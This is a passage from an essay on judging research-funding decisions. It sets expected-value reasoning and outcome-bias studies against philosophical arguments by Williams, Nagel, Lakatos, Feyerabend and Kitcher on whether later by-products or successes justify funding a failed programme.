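Suppose such a file proves that a programme missed its aim but contributed something valuable. Its defenders will usually say that funding it was therefore right. Whether that follows depends on what makes a decision right. Decision analysts judge a decision only by what people knew when they made it. Some philosophers think that success can justify a choice afterwards, or that nobody can appraise a research programme until it has run for a long time. Another defence justifies the research community's decision to spread its bets across many programmes, rather than its bet on any one of them.

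### Judging a bet by its odds

Take a programme that costs 30 and has a 5% chance of producing something worth 1,000. Its expected gain is

5% × 1,000 − 30 = 20,

so it is a good bet, although it will yield nothing 19 times out of 20. If the chance is only 1%, the expected gain is −20 and the programme is a bad bet, even in the one case in a hundred when it pays.

Judging a decision by its odds also means asking whether the funder should have learned more before deciding. Suppose a programme costs 30 and would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded, and the funder thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. The average chance is 3%, so the expected gain from funding it without a review is zero. A review that costs 2 would show which chance is correct. The funder could then fund the programme only if the chance was 5%, for an expected gain of 20. Since that happens half the time,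 the review is worth 10 − 2 = 8 on average. Skipping it is therefore a mistake, even if the programme goes on to succeed.

Most people let the outcome of a decision affect how they judge it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the same bias.

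Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than the description revealed, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The outcome he missed also affected their rating of the safe choice, which was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Funders are judged the same way when an idea they rejected later succeeds elsewhere, as the idea behind the perceptron did.

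In the most striking experiment, the chooser who lost had made the better decision. Students imagined that somebody else was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that each of them would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery" deck. In one version, the chooser tried the mystery deck and then switched. If the first card was red, switching was a mistake, because the card suggested that the mystery deck had more red cards than black. If it was black, switching was sensible. Of the 29 students who read that the chooser won both times, 13 became more willing to let that person decide for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the chooser lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

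In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they too rated successes higher, so some people break a rule they accept. Most of the others apparently didn't accept the rule, and a rating experiment can't show that they were wrong.

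### When an outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes are sometimes relevant. An outsider rarely knows everything the decision-maker knew, so the result is a clue to how good the odds were. Suppose one funder backs 100 programmes with a 5% chance of success and another backs 100 with a 1% chance. On average the first will have five successes and the second will have one. If someone sees a success without knowing who paid for it, the chance that it was a good bet is

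5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%.

For a failure the figure is 95 / (95 + 99) ≈ 49%, so a single failure is almost no evidence against the funder.

A good outcome can be evidence that the original decision was sound, but this argument helps programmes that achieved their aims much more than programmes that left only a useful by-product. A by-product is evidence for the original decision only if well-judged programmes produce by-products more often than badly judged ones. If both produce them equally often, finding one doesn't change the probability that the decision was sound. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rates differ.

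The outcome also matters less as the records improve, because someone with the original proposal, reviews and budget can assess the odds directly. Hershey and Baron later criticised other studies for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study the habit without settling whether it is a bias. That is fair for a psychologist, but someone who uses a legacy to defend a decision has to settle that question.

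### Gauguin's choice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that sometimes only the result can justify a choice. His essay on moral luck, reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, imagines a painter called Gauguin who leaves his family to find out whether he can become a great artist. Gauguin cares about the harm to them and can't know whether he will succeed. Williams thought a rule that lets great artists leave would be no use to a man who doesn't yet know if he is one. He also rejected a rule for people who are "reasonably convinced" of their talent, asking whether Gauguin should consult professors of art. He concluded that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself".

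Funders consult professors, as Open Philanthropy did about MIRI's theorems, and the answers are imperfect but useful. The prospects of a research proposal are therefore easier to judge in advance than those of Williams's painter. But Williams's argument still has some force for a founder with a strange new idea that no expert is qualified to judge.

Williams thought only some kinds of failure would prove Gauguin wrong. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from painting, he will never learn whether he had the gift, and his choice is neither justified nor discredited. If he paints for years and the pictures are bad, the project itself has failed and he was wrong to go. A laboratory fire that ended a research programme would be like the injury. The vortex atom's failure was of the second kind, since its supporters had three decades to explain gravitation and chemistry and never did.

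By Williams's reasoning, only success as a painter could justify Gauguin's decision to leave his family. If his paintings were worthless but his letters home later helped linguists who study Tahitian, the decision would still be unjustified, because he sacrificed his family for his painting. Similarly, the later usefulness of knot tables would not justify the work on vortex atoms, because the theory that work was meant to develop failed. Williams's argument might extend to an idea that other people later make succeed, but he was describing how the person who made the choice can look back on it. Rosenblatt could not look back on the revival of neural networks because he died before it happened.

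Williams's reasoning also excludes most funders. Gauguin's success would shape the life from which he looks back, so he couldn't wholly regret the choice that led to it. But Williams thought that people who make the same kind of decision repeatedly, as grant-makers do, should look back mainly at how well they deliberated, and resolve to do better next time if they deliberated badly. He added that a trustee may not gamble with children's money even if the children would get all the profit, and that winning doesn't remove the objection. A government spending taxes looks more like the trustee than like Gauguin, though a donor who knowingly pays for projects that are unlikely to succeed has accepted the risk.

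The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, objected that Williams had shown something about Gauguin's feelings and not about morality. Williams conceded that success might not allow Gauguin to justify himself to his family. Nagel replied that Gauguin's lack of regret then need not be a moral judgement. A moral judgement that depended on the result would follow from a statement that anyone could make in advance, such as "If I become a great painter, I will be justified."

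Williams answered that a justification can be moral without satisfying everyone. People whom a politician has cheated may rightly go on complaining, even when the rest of us accept that the decision was for the best. That seems correct, but the condition that would justify the decision still has to be stated beforehand, and it is useful to require this of legacy claims. In 1964 the planners of the cancer virus programme could have written, "If we find a vaccine, the money was well spent." To defend the programme by its work on cancer genes, they would have needed something like "If anything valuable comes of this, the money was well spent," a condition that almost any large programme would meet.

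Nagel thought that moral judgment depends on more than intentions. A driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself far more if a child runs into the road than if the road is empty, though his negligence is the same. This conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle, that we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control. Nagel found both the principle and the driver's reaction compelling and offered no way to reconcile them. He distinguished an assessment that is possible in advance from one that must wait for the outcome, because the outcome determines what the person has done. Two funders with the same evidence may therefore have done very different things, if one paid for research that produced a cure and the other for research that produced nothing. But deciding which of them to trust with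 the next grant requires the assessment that was possible in advance, which is the same for both.

### Progress without a deadline

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave a different reason to delay judgement. An experiment never tests a theory alone, because it also relies on theories about the instruments. Scientists can always blame one of those when a result contradicts the theory they are testing. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) concluded that a refutation by itself is not enough reason to drop a theory. Physicists had known for decades that Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory of gravity, but they gave the theory up only when Einstein had a better one.

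Lakatos therefore appraised whole programmes over time. Scientists in a programme protect a core of ideas by changing the assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if those changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away results already known. For example, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by assuming an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted place. They tried the same explanation for Mercury and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

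A degenerating programme can recover. Lakatos's favourite case was William Prout, an English physician who proposed in 1815 that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him. A century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms that weigh about 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly three to one:

(3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5.

Paul Feyerabend, the philosopher who argued that only finished research can supply the right standard for judging it, concluded that Lakatos's standard forbids nothing. If any programme may recover, the standard never requires researchers to stop. Adding a time limit doesn't help, because a programme abandoned at the deadline might have recovered the next day.

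Lakatos replied in 1971 that it is rational to stay with a degenerating programme, as long as one admits the risk and keeps an honest public record of how it is doing against its rivals. He also thought that journals should generally refuse papers from such programmes and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. Defenders of failed programmes can therefore cite him to support scientists' freedom to persist, but not to argue that others must fund the work.

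Lakatos never explained when a foundation should start refusing to fund a degenerating programme. Schindler's *Beyond footnotes*, a recent paper on Lakatos's use of history, points out a similar gap. Lakatos allowed philosophers to overrule leading scientists who keep working on such a programme, but didn't say when they should. Schindler also notes that, in his own example, Lakatos wrote as if Prout had known chlorine's true weight and kept his theory anyway. Lakatos admitted only in a footnote that Prout had believed the weight was 36. Schindler considers this a minor distortion, but it makes Prout look more steadfast than he was, and people who tell the story of a revived idea are often tempted to improve it in this way.

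A funder can answer Feyerabend without proving that an idea is dead. Suppose an idea is as likely to be sound as hopeless, and a sound one has a 20% chance of success in each year of work. A year costs 3 and success is worth 100, so the work is worth funding while the chance of success in the coming year is above 3%. That chance starts at 10%. After n years without success, the chance that the idea is sound is

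0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1).

After seven years without success, the probability that the idea is sound is about 17%, which gives a 3.5% chance of success in the next year. After eight years the figures are 14% and 2.9%, so the funder should stop. Somebody may later revive the idea, and people will then call the funder short-sighted, but stopping was still the right decision given the odds at the time.

New evidence can justify starting again. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the chance of atomic weights lying so close to whole numbers by accident was at most one in a thousand. Chlorine's atomic weight was still unexplained, but a funder at the time would have had good reason to reconsider Prout's idea.

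### A portfolio and its members

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its work. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule by one of two methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten teams and that the popular method has a 60% chance of success if all ten use it. With seven teams the chance is 55%, and the other three have a 25% chance with the unpopular method. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

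1 − (0.45 × 0.75) ≈ 66%.

The community does better when three teams use the method that everyone considers worse. Kitcher argued that personal ambition can produce this division without any planning. If seven teams share a 55% chance of success with the popular method and three share a 25% chance with the unpopular one, each team's share is about 8% in either group. A scientist who wants the prize therefore has no reason to avoid the unpopular method.

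Many funders accept frequent failures for the chance of a few large successes. Venture capitalists expect a few companies to pay for all the others. In 2016, Open Philanthropy called its version of this approach "hits-based giving" and said it was open to projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if the possible gain was large enough. Such a funder should expect many failures, so one failed programme doesn't prove that the funder chose badly.

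But a good portfolio can contain bad programmes. Suppose a funder backs 15 programmes with a 5% chance of producing something worth 1,000 and 5 with a 1% chance, each at a cost of 30. The expected gain is

15 × 20 − 5 × 20 = 200.

The portfolio is worth having, but it would be worth 300 more without the five long shots. The head of one of those five programmes could truthfully tell donors that most ambitious research fails and that the portfolio as a whole paid off, but neither fact is a reason to have included that programme.

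A programme is worth supporting if it adds enough to what the others would achieve without it. In the chemists' case, the three teams with the unpopular method raise the community's chance of success from 55% to 66%. Another method that could work only when the popular one also worked would add nothing, however good its own odds were. MIRI could fairly make this argument in 2016, when hardly anyone else was working on its problem. Kitcher's argument changes what a funder should estimate, but the funder still has to estimate it before knowing the results, from the evidence available at the time.

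### Benefits that any programme would bring

Almost any large programme would train people, as the Fifth Generation did. Suppose general spillovers like this are worth 15 in each of the two programmes that cost 30. The expected gain rises from 20 to 35 for the programme with a 5% chance and from −20 to −5 for the one with a 1% chance. The first is still ahead by 40. If the spillovers are worth 25, even the worse programme is better than spending nothing, but it is still 40 behind. General spillovers are therefore a reason to pay for research, but not to choose one programme over another that would produce them equally well.

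Defenders of particle accelerators often cite the World Wide Web as an unplanned benefit. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where thousands of visiting scientists used incompatible computers and had trouble keeping track of information. This problem came from having a large, scattered collaboration with high turnover, and it could have arisen in another science. Although CERN deserves credit for the web, the web is a better argument for funding large collaborations with good programmers than for studying particles.

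Some spillovers are specific enough to count in a comparison of rival projects. Big accelerators need superconducting magnets, which medical scanners also use. Planners could reasonably have expected some benefit to medicine from building these magnets, and a rival project without them would not have offered it.

### What a true claim still supports

If a research programme did lead to a later benefit, the people responsible deserve credit for it, whether or not they intended it. Tait deserves credit for his knot tables even though the atoms that inspired them did not exist. The benefit can also be a reason for gratitude. Williams noted that anyone who values Gauguin's paintings has reason to be glad that he tried. His family need not share that feeling. Similarly, taxpayers can be glad that the virus programme helped researchers find cancer genes and still object that the government promised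 them a vaccine.

A legacy is evidence of a team's judgement only if that judgement made the legacy more likely. In Baron and Hershey's example, a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to expect more red cards from it, but one from an ordinary, reshuffled deck is not, because everyone already knows its odds. A team has shown some skill if it predicted in writing that others would need its tool and then built it well, but has mostly been lucky if its discarded data happened to help strangers. A team can also show good judgement without leaving any legacy. A claim like the MIRI employee's "right bet" needs evidence from the time MIRI made the bet.

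The case for a new grant also depends on the premise that it will probably achieve more than any other use of the money. A past benefit supports this premise only if whatever produced it is still present, such as the same people, method or kind of problem. Suppose a team that once produced a by-product worth 60 asks for another 100, and has a one-in-ten chance of producing another by-product of the same value. That chance adds 6 to the expected return, so the other 94 needed to break even must come from somewhere else, usually the new project's main aim. If the team has also changed its work, as MIRI has, it has to explain why success at the old work is evidence that it will be good at the new work.
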